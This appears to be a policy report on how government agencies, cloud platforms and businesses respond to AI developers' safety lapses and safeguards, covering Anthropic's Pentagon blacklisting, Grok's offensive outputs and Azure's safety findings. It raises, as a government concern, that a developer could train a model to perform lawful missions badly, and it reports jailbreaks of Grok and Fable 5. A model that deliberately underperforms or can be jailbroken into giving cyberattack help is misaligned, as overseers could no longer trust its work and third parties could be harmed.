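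Anthropic cannot switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, as the government eventually conceded, but future versions are a harder problem. The department will want newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. A developer that disapproved of some lawful missions could train the next version to perform them badly, and the department's tests might miss it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that Lin had underestimated this uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

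Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, also wrote that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability, although it found serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth did.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answers that the Pentagon could have bought another model. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch suppliers, and even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, said the Pentagon was free to choose any vendor. Switching would not have required the Treasury to drop Claude or defence contractors to stop using it for unrelated work.

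The timing also supports Anthropic's claim that the government punished it for speaking out. The two limits had been in place for about two years, and no one had recorded a supply-chain concern. In his memo, Michael attributed the increase in risk partly to the company's insistence on its terms, but also to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Two days after writing the memo, Michael said a new contract was very close, which he is unlikely to have said if he truly feared sabotage.

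The government kept working with Anthropic despite treating it as a potential saboteur. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and senior White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The studies of defence fraud found similar leniency towards contractors that the government could not easily replace.

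The Pentagon has a good case for refusing to buy Claude, or for removing it from systems where an unexpected refusal could lead to deaths. Its case is much weaker for the measures that reached civilian agencies and contractors' private business. Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so Anthropic's refusal to accept that term would probably have ended its military work however politely the company had behaved. Anthropic's public criticism better explains why the punishment went so much further.

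### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, section 3252 of Title 10, which governs the military, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law.

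In San Francisco, Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth on 26 March. She made the block permanent on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused the statute. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

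The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case, because it found that the harm of interfering in military purchasing during an active conflict outweighed a contained financial risk to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

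Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. Lin had no authority to overturn the designation under the 2018 law, although Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented the announcement as a contradiction of her decision a week earlier. The government also told the D.C. Circuit that her decision did not overturn that designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

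On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. The court also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive, although she was judging a wider set of measures.

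Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the surrounding words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports.

The majority's reading could apply to other AI developers too. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If a supplier's power to alter a model is a security risk whatever its motives, then xAI also poses that risk, since it can alter Grok and had done so the previous July. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon what it would not agree to.

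On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling removed the legal basis for the government-wide ban, but it doesn't oblige any civilian agency to buy Claude again. Some contractors may drop Anthropic anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

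### The penalty for a safeguard

GSA and the Pentagon dealt with both xAI's lapse and Anthropic's refusal, which makes the difference in their responses easier to see.

| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Grok praised Hitler, 8 July 2025 | The company refused any lawful use, 26 February 2026 |
| GSA's Schedule | Removed after at least 6 days, back on sale by day 52 | Removed after 1 day |
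| The Pentagon | Announced a contract after 6 days | Signed the designation after 5 days |
| Military contractors | Free to keep buying | Told to end all business with the company |

Federal buyers could therefore penalize an AI developer heavily, acting within a day across dozens of agencies and alarming private customers as well. They did little of this to xAI, partly because of whom each company's fault affected. Grok's output insulted strangers, whereas Anthropic's limits restricted what the buyer itself could do. Based on studies of corporate misconduct, one would expect a stronger reaction to Anthropic's limits, but not a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. That ban owed more to a political quarrel than to ordinary purchasing.

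Anthropic's limits were precautions, not a lapse, and were meant to protect third parties such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near a malfunctioning weapon. A developer that watched both cases would learn that it could keep its federal contracts after offending the public, but might lose billions if it publicly refused to remove a safeguard.

Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions on military use during quiet negotiations, before anyone threatened it with a designation. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon therefore changed what several developers would permit, but the only dispute the public heard much about was over the two limits Anthropic refused to give up. Anthropic kept those limits even after the designation, perhaps because most of its income came from elsewhere.

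Congress may limit the penalty. A defence bill under discussion in July would have stopped the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That would prevent such a designation from scaring away a developer's other customers. The Pentagon could still require its own contracts to allow any lawful use, and buy only from companies that agreed.

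## Cloud platforms that resell other companies' models

GSA took Grok off its purchasing list and then put it back, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Cloud platforms with doubts about a model have mostly kept selling it but added tests, filters or a delay.

A platform can set conditions because it controls how its customers get the model. It decides whether to list the model and at what stage of release: a private preview for invited customers only, a public preview open to everyone, or general availability, which means the platform considers the model ready for finished products. The platform also sets the default filters. Azure uses AI Content Safety, separate software that checks for hate, violence and sexual content and can block it.

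The platform also handles service guarantees and billing. For the models Microsoft sells directly, a customer needs only one licence and gets support from Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026). A bank could therefore use Grok without dealing with xAI, and its purchasing staff might treat Microsoft's listing of the model as proof that someone had checked it.

### Conflicting motives

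Platforms earn money when customers use the models they list, so they have a reason to list as many as possible. Most also have other interests in the developers. Amazon and Google resell Claude and own stakes in Anthropic, and Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, resells Grok, and in return xAI trains and runs new versions of Grok on Oracle's computers, according to TechTarget's *Oracle adds xAI Grok models to OCI*. If Grok lost customers, Oracle could lose some of what xAI pays it for computing, as well as its own sales of Grok.

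Microsoft had conflicting interests. OpenAI was its main partner for building Copilot, and Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But The Verge's Tom Warren reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025) that Microsoft also wanted to host everyone's models, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pushed to get Grok onto Azure. Such conflicts make a platform's decisions hard to interpret. It could delay a model out of caution or to favour a partner, and it could list one quickly because the model tested well or to please the developer.

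### Grok 3 and the "white genocide" answers

In mid-May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its answers to unrelated questions on X. Musk had often shared the same conspiracy theory, according to AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish those instructions, change how it reviewed edits to them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

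On 19 May, days after the episode, Microsoft announced at its Build conference that Azure would sell Grok 3. Musk appeared in a recorded conversation with Nadella and, without mentioning South Africa, said there would always be some mistakes.

Microsoft set few conditions. Customers could try Grok 3 free for two weeks, after which it cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. They could choose whether to filter its answers and how strictly, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Azure AI Foundry, since renamed Microsoft Foundry, is the part of Azure that sells models. Grok 3 came with the same service guarantees as Azure's other models, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*.

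Microsoft had a reasonable case for going ahead. Azure's customers write their own prompts, so an employee tampering with xAI's prompt could not have made a bank's chatbot talk about South Africa. But the episode showed that somebody at xAI could change a public product without proper review, and xAI had not had time to keep its promises.

### Grok 4 held back

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the chatbot praised Hitler. Microsoft had been about to launch it on Azure, and it usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out. Tom Warren's sources said the posts set off alarm bells inside the company. Microsoft red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July, and one source described some of the early reports as "very ugly". By 7 August, Microsoft was working on a private preview for a handful of customers and had announced no date for a wider release.

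The posts came before Grok 4, so an earlier version presumably wrote them. Microsoft delayed Grok 4 but seems to have kept selling Grok 3, since GSA could still reach it through Azure at the end of July. Withdrawing Grok 3 would have broken software that customers had already built, whereas delaying Grok 4 only kept them waiting. Platforms are probably most willing to act on a lapse just before a launch, when few customers depend on the model.

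Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale in late September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes a month of work with xAI on responsible design, along with safety tests and compliance checks. The content filter was now on by default. The price, which included the filter, was $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens.

On the model card, the page that describes a model to customers, Microsoft reported that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) adds that the model had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Microsoft warned on the card that the filter might not cover every kind of harm, and told customers to run their own evaluations before putting Grok 4 into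 production. It still decided that the model was fit to sell with a filter and a warning.

Microsoft set stricter conditions for later Grok models, while its findings on them stayed poor. On 27 February 2026, it added Grok 4.1 Fast with a safety prompt that customers could not turn off (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). For Grok 4.3, it required customers to use both safety instructions and the filter, but conceded that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks" (Microsoft, *grok-4.3*).

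| Model on Azure | Microsoft's published finding | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, May 2025 | None at launch | Filter optional and adjustable |
| Grok 4, September 2025 | Less aligned than its other directly sold models | Filter on by default |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | Increased risks in safety testing | Safety prompt that customers cannot disable |
| Grok 4.3, 2026 | Less safe, and easier to jailbreak | Filter and safety instructions required |

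These findings are useful to buyers because they compare Grok with its rivals and, unlike the NSA's classified review, are public. But customers who read only Microsoft's announcements could miss them. *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), the April 2026 announcement, repeated xAI's praise for the model's reliability and did not mention any poor safety result. The model's card did include one, but it referred to Grok 4.1, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had tested the new version separately. Microsoft's announcement of Grok 4.6, reposted in Argonsys' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, also had no safety warning. Grok 4.6 may have done better, but the April announcement shows that a missing warning is not enough to conclude that.

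### What the delay cost xAI

Grok 4 reached Azure's customers about eleven weeks after xAI released it. Neither xAI nor Microsoft has published what xAI lost in that time. Tom Warren called the Azure listing important to xAI because it gave the company direct access to Microsoft's business customers, but he didn't estimate what that access was worth.

The loss was probably small, as a hypothetical example suggests. At Azure's eventual prices, a customer that sent one billion tokens a month and received 200 million would have paid $11,000 a month, or about $28,000 over the eleven weeks. If 500 such customers had bought nothing while they waited, the lost sales would have totalled $14 million. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, and Microsoft would presumably have kept part of that $14 million. Some of those customers could also have bought Grok 4 directly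 from xAI.

The delay may have hurt xAI more by giving competitors a head start. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Tom Warren expected it on Azure the same day. A company choosing a model for a new product that month could have tested GPT-5 there but not Grok 4, and might not have tested again in October. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available only on 27 February 2026, nearly eight months after xAI released it, which would have mattered to companies that avoid building on previews. But Microsoft also launched Grok 4.6 as a preview, so preview status is not in itself a punishment.

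The posts probably caused at least part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also assumed they played some part. But Microsoft might have red-teamed Grok 4 anyway and held it back because the results were bad. Its ties to OpenAI are a less convincing explanation, because it had the same ties in May, when it hurried to add Grok 3.

Microsoft's Azure took in more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, so waiting a few months to offer Grok 4 would hardly have affected its revenue.

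### Whom the filters protect

Azure's filter checks what passes between an Azure customer and Microsoft's copy of Grok. If an airline built a chatbot on that copy, the filter could protect the airline from embarrassment and its passengers from abuse. Neither the filter nor the locked safety prompt protects people who use Grok on X, because xAI runs the chatbot there itself.

People on X would have benefited only if Microsoft had persuaded xAI to change the model itself or take more care with the model's instructions. Microsoft described joint work on Grok 4's design and said it would continue to harden the model, but it identified no change xAI made to Grok on X. Conditional hosting can therefore make a model acceptable to a platform's customers without making the people it harmed any safer. It may also reduce the pressure on the developer, since customers who would have left over an unfiltered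 Grok can now stay.

The filters also leave much of the work to customers. Microsoft tells them to run their own evaluations and expects them to follow its code of conduct. A large bank can do that, but a small company that chose Azure because it had no safety team probably cannot.

### Oracle, Amazon and Google

Oracle began offering Grok 3 almost as early as Microsoft did. It opened the model on 22 May 2025 to customers who signed up for a beta test, according to Oracle's *The xAI platform for OCI Generative AI is available in Beta* (2025), and launched it publicly on 17 June, three weeks before the Hitler posts.

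Amazon first listed xAI on 15 June 2026, with Grok 4.3, almost thirteen months after Microsoft added Grok 3. Amazon did not explain the timing, which could reflect safety concerns, weak demand or slow negotiations. Its announcement, AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), recommends the model for customer support, among other uses. At the time, Microsoft was warning its own customers that the same model was more likely than others to produce hateful, sexual or violent content. On 28 August, Amazon added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud, its service for US government work.

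Google also sells Grok, but it is unclear when it began. The oldest version listed in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* is Grok 4.20, which reached Azure in April 2026, though Google may have sold and retired earlier versions. Customers buy Grok through Google's usual billing and governance tools, according to xAI's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Amazon offers Grok 4.6 with the logging and account controls customers already use for other models, and lets them keep their data in the United States, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Neither company is known to have published a safety comparison like Microsoft's.

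No platform is known to have restricted Grok because of the sexualised images of January 2026. Oracle made Grok 4.1 Fast generally available on 21 January, according to its *Use xAI Grok 4.1 Fast in OCI Generative AI* (2026), while governments were still condemning the images. In March, Oracle announced plans to offer Grok to US government customers. Microsoft introduced its locked safety prompt a month after the scandal, partly to deal with explicit content, but attributed the move to its own test results.

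The platforms had a better excuse here than in July. As Fortune explained, the pictures came from Grok Imagine, an image generator, whereas the Grok models on Azure produce only text. Microsoft therefore could not have stopped the abuse by changing what it sold. Microsoft and Oracle could have refused to do business with xAI until it fixed the generator, but neither did.

### DeepSeek

The platforms hosted a controversial developer's models before they hosted Grok. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and several governments soon banned its app from official devices, largely because they feared the Chinese state could obtain users' data. Nadella nevertheless rushed to get R1 onto Azure. Tom Warren wrote that the turnaround was unusually quick and set a new standard inside Microsoft. Google's platform also offers DeepSeek's models, according to LiteLLM's *Vertex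 AI*, and in August 2026 Google added a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

The bans did not conflict with the listings, because DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a cloud company can run its own copy without sending anything to China. Hosting removed the danger that worried governments most, the one to users of DeepSeek's own app, but not any political slant that DeepSeek had trained into the model.

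Hosting solved less of the problem with Grok. It separated Azure's customers from xAI's instructions, which had caused the trouble in May and, by xAI's account, in July. But Microsoft found in tests that Grok 4 itself was more likely than other models to produce harmful content, and hosting could not change that. This may be why Microsoft was quick to host R1 and slow to host Grok 4, although Nadella may also have thought that more customers wanted R1.

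### Whether a platform has ever dropped a frontier model

No major cloud platform is known to have dropped a frontier model over safety. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude for non-Pentagon work after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. In the closest case, in June 2026, a platform's chief executive complained to the government and so helped get a model taken offline.

Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that researchers had obtained information for cyberattacks from Fable 5, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). The government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut off access to both worldwide. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this happened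 three days after the launch, over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed, and that Anthropic called the government's action disproportionate.

Jassy's part in this is uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, says Jassy's phone call set off the crackdown, but The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that a Reuters source said only that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns. The concerns seem to have come from research by Amazon's security team, according to Park (2026), in *Amazon CEO Sparked Government Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models*.

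Jassy was acting against some of his company's interests, because Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. But a cloud company has a lot to lose from a model that helps hackers, because its data centres and customers are obvious targets. According to Google Cloud, Google was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by 1 September.

Amazon added Grok 4.3 to its catalogue days after the government's order. Microsoft had found Grok 4.3 easier to jailbreak than rival models, but it was probably much less capable of a serious cyberattack than Fable 5. Amazon appears to have worried more about the harm a model could do to computer networks than about its developer's record of offending the public.

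## Enterprise customers' choice of AI supplier

Microsoft sold Grok with a filter and a warning, and left its customers to decide whether to use it. Those customers can refuse a developer before signing a contract or switch later. Switching means moving some or all of a company's AI work to another developer's model, whether or not the company cancels a contract. Companies rarely announce a switch, so the evidence comes from firms that monitor corporate networks, process corporate payments or survey buyers. Most of these firms have products or services to sell, which could bias what they report.

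### How a company vets a supplier

A large company choosing an AI supplier usually starts with a security questionnaire. The supplier has to explain where it stores customers' data, who can read it, whether it trains models on it and how quickly it would report a breach. These questions might well have revealed the weakness that let private Grok conversations appear in Google's search results in 2025, but they would have missed Grok's praise of Hitler unless the buyer had also asked how the model behaves.

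The buyer then asks for certificates. A SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's account of a supplier's controls over its systems, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both cover how a company controls changes to its software. According to xAI, those controls failed in May 2025, when someone altered Grok's instructions without authorisation. But the supplier decides which systems the auditor examines, and could leave out a chatbot on a social network. ISO 42001, a newer standard for AI, requires a company to assess how its systems affect people, though a company with a process for this can still publish a careless update.

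Lawyers negotiate indemnities, which commonly cover copyright claims over a model's output. A safety lapse would matter in these negotiations if the buyer's lawyers thought it made a lawsuit against their company more likely.

Finally, the IT department decides whether employees may open an AI app. Netskope's *To Grok or not to Grok* describes the usual policy towards new AI apps as "block first and ask questions later". Netskope, which sells blocking software, recommends this policy. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, 75 per cent of the organisations Netskope tracks put blocks on the DeepSeek app. Softer controls let only some employees use an app, direct people to an approved alternative, or stop them from pasting in confidential material.

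These controls are mostly meant to prevent leaks. Personal, financial, medical and other regulated data accounted for 54 per cent of the AI policy violations that Netskope recorded, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. Many employees avoid the controls anyway, according to Akamai's *Nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security* (2026), though Akamai sells security products.

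Blocking the chatbot could be a customer's fastest response to a lapse like Grok's. A security chief who read about the posts on 9 July could have blocked it the same day, without waiting for a contract to expire. The customer might not review the questionnaire and the certificates again until renewal.

### Moving work without cancelling

Many companies that buy AI from one developer already pay another that could replace it. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly AI Index showing the share of its US business customers that pay each developer. In January 2026, about 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The share of all businesses in the index paying both had doubled in a year, to 16 per cent. Each developer was losing around 4 per cent of its customers a month. OpenAI's losses were too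 small to explain Anthropic's growth, so most of Anthropic's new customers were adding a second supplier.

A company with two AI suppliers can punish one of them without telling anybody. Suppose it spends $60,000 a month with one developer and $40,000 with another. After a lapse at the first, it moves half of that developer's work to the second. The first developer loses $30,000 a month, but the company keeps both contracts and still appears in the AI Index as a customer of both. Importers often punished their suppliers with partial cuts like this.

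Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) calls the cost of switching between models minimal. Companies can also buy routers, which send each request to whichever model suits it and let a company change supplier by changing a setting. Five of the top software vendors that Ramp (2026) listed in August sold routers or similar services. Some companies have set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. They did this to save money, but a company could use the same setting to avoid a developer it no longer trusted.

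Switching suppliers takes more work when a company has built software on one developer's tools for running agents. In an August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 companies with OpenAI's agent platform used it as their main one (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Those 52 would have to rebuild and retest their agents before switching.

Quiet switching also makes it hard for a developer to tell that it is being penalized for a safety lapse. A customer might send fewer requests one month because of a scandal, a rival's price cut or the August holidays. Unless the customer explains the drop, the developer has little reason to respond by becoming safer.

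### Grok on corporate networks

Reuters reported in May 2026 that Grok had failed to catch on with businesses, much as it had failed with federal agencies. According to updated Netskope figures it cited, 2 in every 1,000 corporate users used Grok, down from a peak of 5. Grok's users spent less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT's users spent with ChatGPT.

Netskope dates the peak in workplace use of Grok to March 2025, four months before the Hitler posts and ten months before the sexualised images, so neither started the decline. Hardly anyone used Grok at work until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Curiosity about the new model pushed use up to 5 in 1,000, but by the end of May it had fallen below 4. At that rate it would have reached 2 by the autumn without any scandal. The lapses may have discouraged some people from returning, but there is no sign of this in the figures.

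Companies had also started blocking Grok before the posts. Nearly 30 per cent of the organisations Netskope tracks blocked it in April 2025 and 29 per cent in May, when at least 61 per cent had softer limits. Netskope suggests these policies may have reduced Grok's use. The policies were mostly a precaution against any new app until companies had reviewed its security and governance.

If companies had punished xAI by blocking its chatbot, Grok, the block rate should have jumped in July 2025 or January 2026. If anything, Netskope's findings from later in 2025 point the other way. Grok's block rate was falling, though it was still among the ten most blocked AI apps, and it had entered the ten most used for the first time, according to Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs*. Some of the fall in the block rate may have come before the posts. The usage ranking is based on how many organisations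 have at least one person using an app, so Grok could rise in it even if few people in each organisation used it.

Netskope's customers pay for tight control over their networks, so they are probably warier than most companies. Its figures for the chatbot are also weak evidence about businesses that build Grok into their own software through an API or a cloud platform.

### Payments to xAI

Payments are better evidence of a company's choice than an employee's visit to a website. In July 2025, the month Grok praised Hitler, the share of businesses paying xAI more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, according to Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2025, *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*). The share held flat in August (Kharazian, 2025, *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch*).

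| Month | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.6% | 9.6% | 33.4% |
| July 2025 | 1.5% | 11.1% | 35.1% |
| August 2025 | about 1.5% | about 12% | 35% |
| February 2026 | under 2% | 24.4% | about 34% |
| July 2026 | 4% | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September 2026 | 4.1% | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 6.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

A separate set of Ramp figures, drawn from procurement and renewals, shows the same pattern. Among larger companies that had any generative AI supplier, 5 per cent used xAI in June 2025, 7 per cent in July and 8 per cent in August. The share then stayed at 7 or 8 per cent until November.

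xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts and raised $10 billion the same month, which Bacon (2025) says drew significant attention. These events are far more likely than the posts to have attracted these customers. Growth might have been faster without the posts, but xAI gained more customers than it lost in the month of its most notorious lapse, so any loss of customers due to the posts was smaller than the gain from the new model.

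The months after January 2026 look more like a penalty for a safety lapse. ICAI's *xAI Unveils Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* reports that xAI announced two plans for companies on 31 December. Days later, Grok's image tools caused an international scandal over sexualised images. In February fewer than 2 per cent of businesses were paying xAI, so the new plans had brought in few customers, while Anthropic was growing quickly. The scandal may be part of the reason, but xAI's share had barely moved since August, so the stagnation began before it.

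Whatever had held xAI back had eased by July 2026, when its share grew faster than in any month since the previous July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Grok 4.5 came out that month. In October its share rose by 2.2 points, to more than four times the level of July 2025. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) attributes the rise to strong coding tools and a popular agent called Grokbot. SpaceX's release of Grok 4.7 in late September, with what *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as safety upgrades, may also have helped. So may the programme SpaceX introduced in October for consultants and software firms that sell Grok to companies, which had more than 130 early participants, according to *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (Kovar, 2026).

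A serious limitation of the index is that it counts any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so a company with one cheap subscription counts as much as one spending millions. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. If xAI's sales are similarly concentrated, it could have lost two or three very large accounts after a lapse while its customer count rose. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, and Ramp sells software for controlling AI spending, so it gains when companies worry about their AI bills, though it has no obvious reason to favour xAI.

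SpaceX's AI revenue would not show whether businesses are choosing Grok, because much of it comes from renting computing power to rivals such as Google and Anthropic (Lange, 2026, *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*).

### Grok subscriptions for SpaceX's bankers

Some of Grok's largest corporate sales may have had little to do with its quality or safety. According to Reuters, the New York Times reported on 3 April 2026 that Musk was requiring banks and other advisers on SpaceX's share sale to buy Grok subscriptions. Some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year and had begun connecting Grok to their IT systems.

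The report relied on four unnamed people for the requirement and three for the spending, according to TechSpot. Musk and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters, and the banks either declined to comment or did not reply immediately. A later Bloomberg story, *Goldman CEO Slides Into Musk’s DMs During Bid to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026), fits the account. It reports that Goldman Sachs's chief executive messaged Musk on X while the bank was seeking the lead role in the sale, which helped to highlight the bank's commitments to Musk's businesses, including xAI. The subscriptions are therefore likely but unconfirmed.

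The banks had reason to agree because they could expect more than $500 million in fees from the sale, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Wants SpaceX IPO Banks to Become Grok Subscribers*. The article also reports that they signed up after Musk insisted, and that he asked them to advertise on X as well. A bank that stood to earn $100 million in fees could pay $20 million for Grok, never use it, and still be $80 million ahead.

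Banks are among the most cautious buyers of software, and these purchases came within about three months of the image scandal. If the reports are right, xAI's record did not stop banks from buying when refusing might have lost them a much larger deal. The subscriptions probably did little to raise xAI's share in Ramp's index, because a few banks could not have moved it by two points. The subscriptions could make up a larger part of xAI's revenue, since five banks paying $20 million each would add $100 million a year, about 3 per cent of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment.

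### Surveys of buyers

Menlo Ventures, which publishes the best-known ranking of AI suppliers, is an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Its *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic received 55 per cent of enterprise spending on model APIs, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI received 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for all other suppliers, including xAI. The estimates draw on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

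Menlo explains the ranking by saying that "money follows capability". It infers this mainly from spending patterns, which are weaker evidence than asking buyers why they rejected a supplier. Menlo also owns Anthropic shares, so it benefits if people believe that Anthropic's models are the most capable. But saying that buyers chose Anthropic for safety would have flattered the company just as much, and Menlo did not say that.

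Marshall's survey for VentureBeat, a technology publication, produced a different ranking. Of 162 companies that named a main platform for running agents, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic. Both surveys could be right, because a company may spend heavily on Claude for its programmers while running its agents on OpenAI's platform.

Price matters as well as capability. A month after its release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from the company, even though Ramp called it the best model ever to reach the market. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship model.

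Vineet Jain, who runs the software company Egnyte, told Reuters that Grok could lose corporate customers because of a poor record. He said its low use in government suggested it lacked the security rigour federal agencies require, and that some corporate buyers would see this as a red flag. Jain was talking about harm to the customer and did not mention the posts.

### The claim that safety sells

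Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and its growth among businesses is the main evidence that buyers reward safety. About one in 25 businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in early 2025. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share had risen to nearly one in four by February 2026, and that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3 per cent.

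In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian makes the best case for doubting that performance alone explains Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which was cheaper and arguably ahead on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and it won about 70 per cent of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies. Kharazian points to the backlash over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which sharpened the contrast between the companies. He also suggests that Claude had become "cool", and that using it was as much a sign of identity as a choice of technology.

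The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, but it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on the 26th, too late to explain much of that gain. March fits better. The changes Axios reported for April imply that Anthropic gained about six points in March, when the dispute was at its height, assuming Ramp had not revised its earlier figures. But OpenAI's share seems to have risen slightly that month too, and fell only in April. Some buyers may have admired Anthropic's stand, but defence contractors were reviewing their use of Claude because they feared losing government work.

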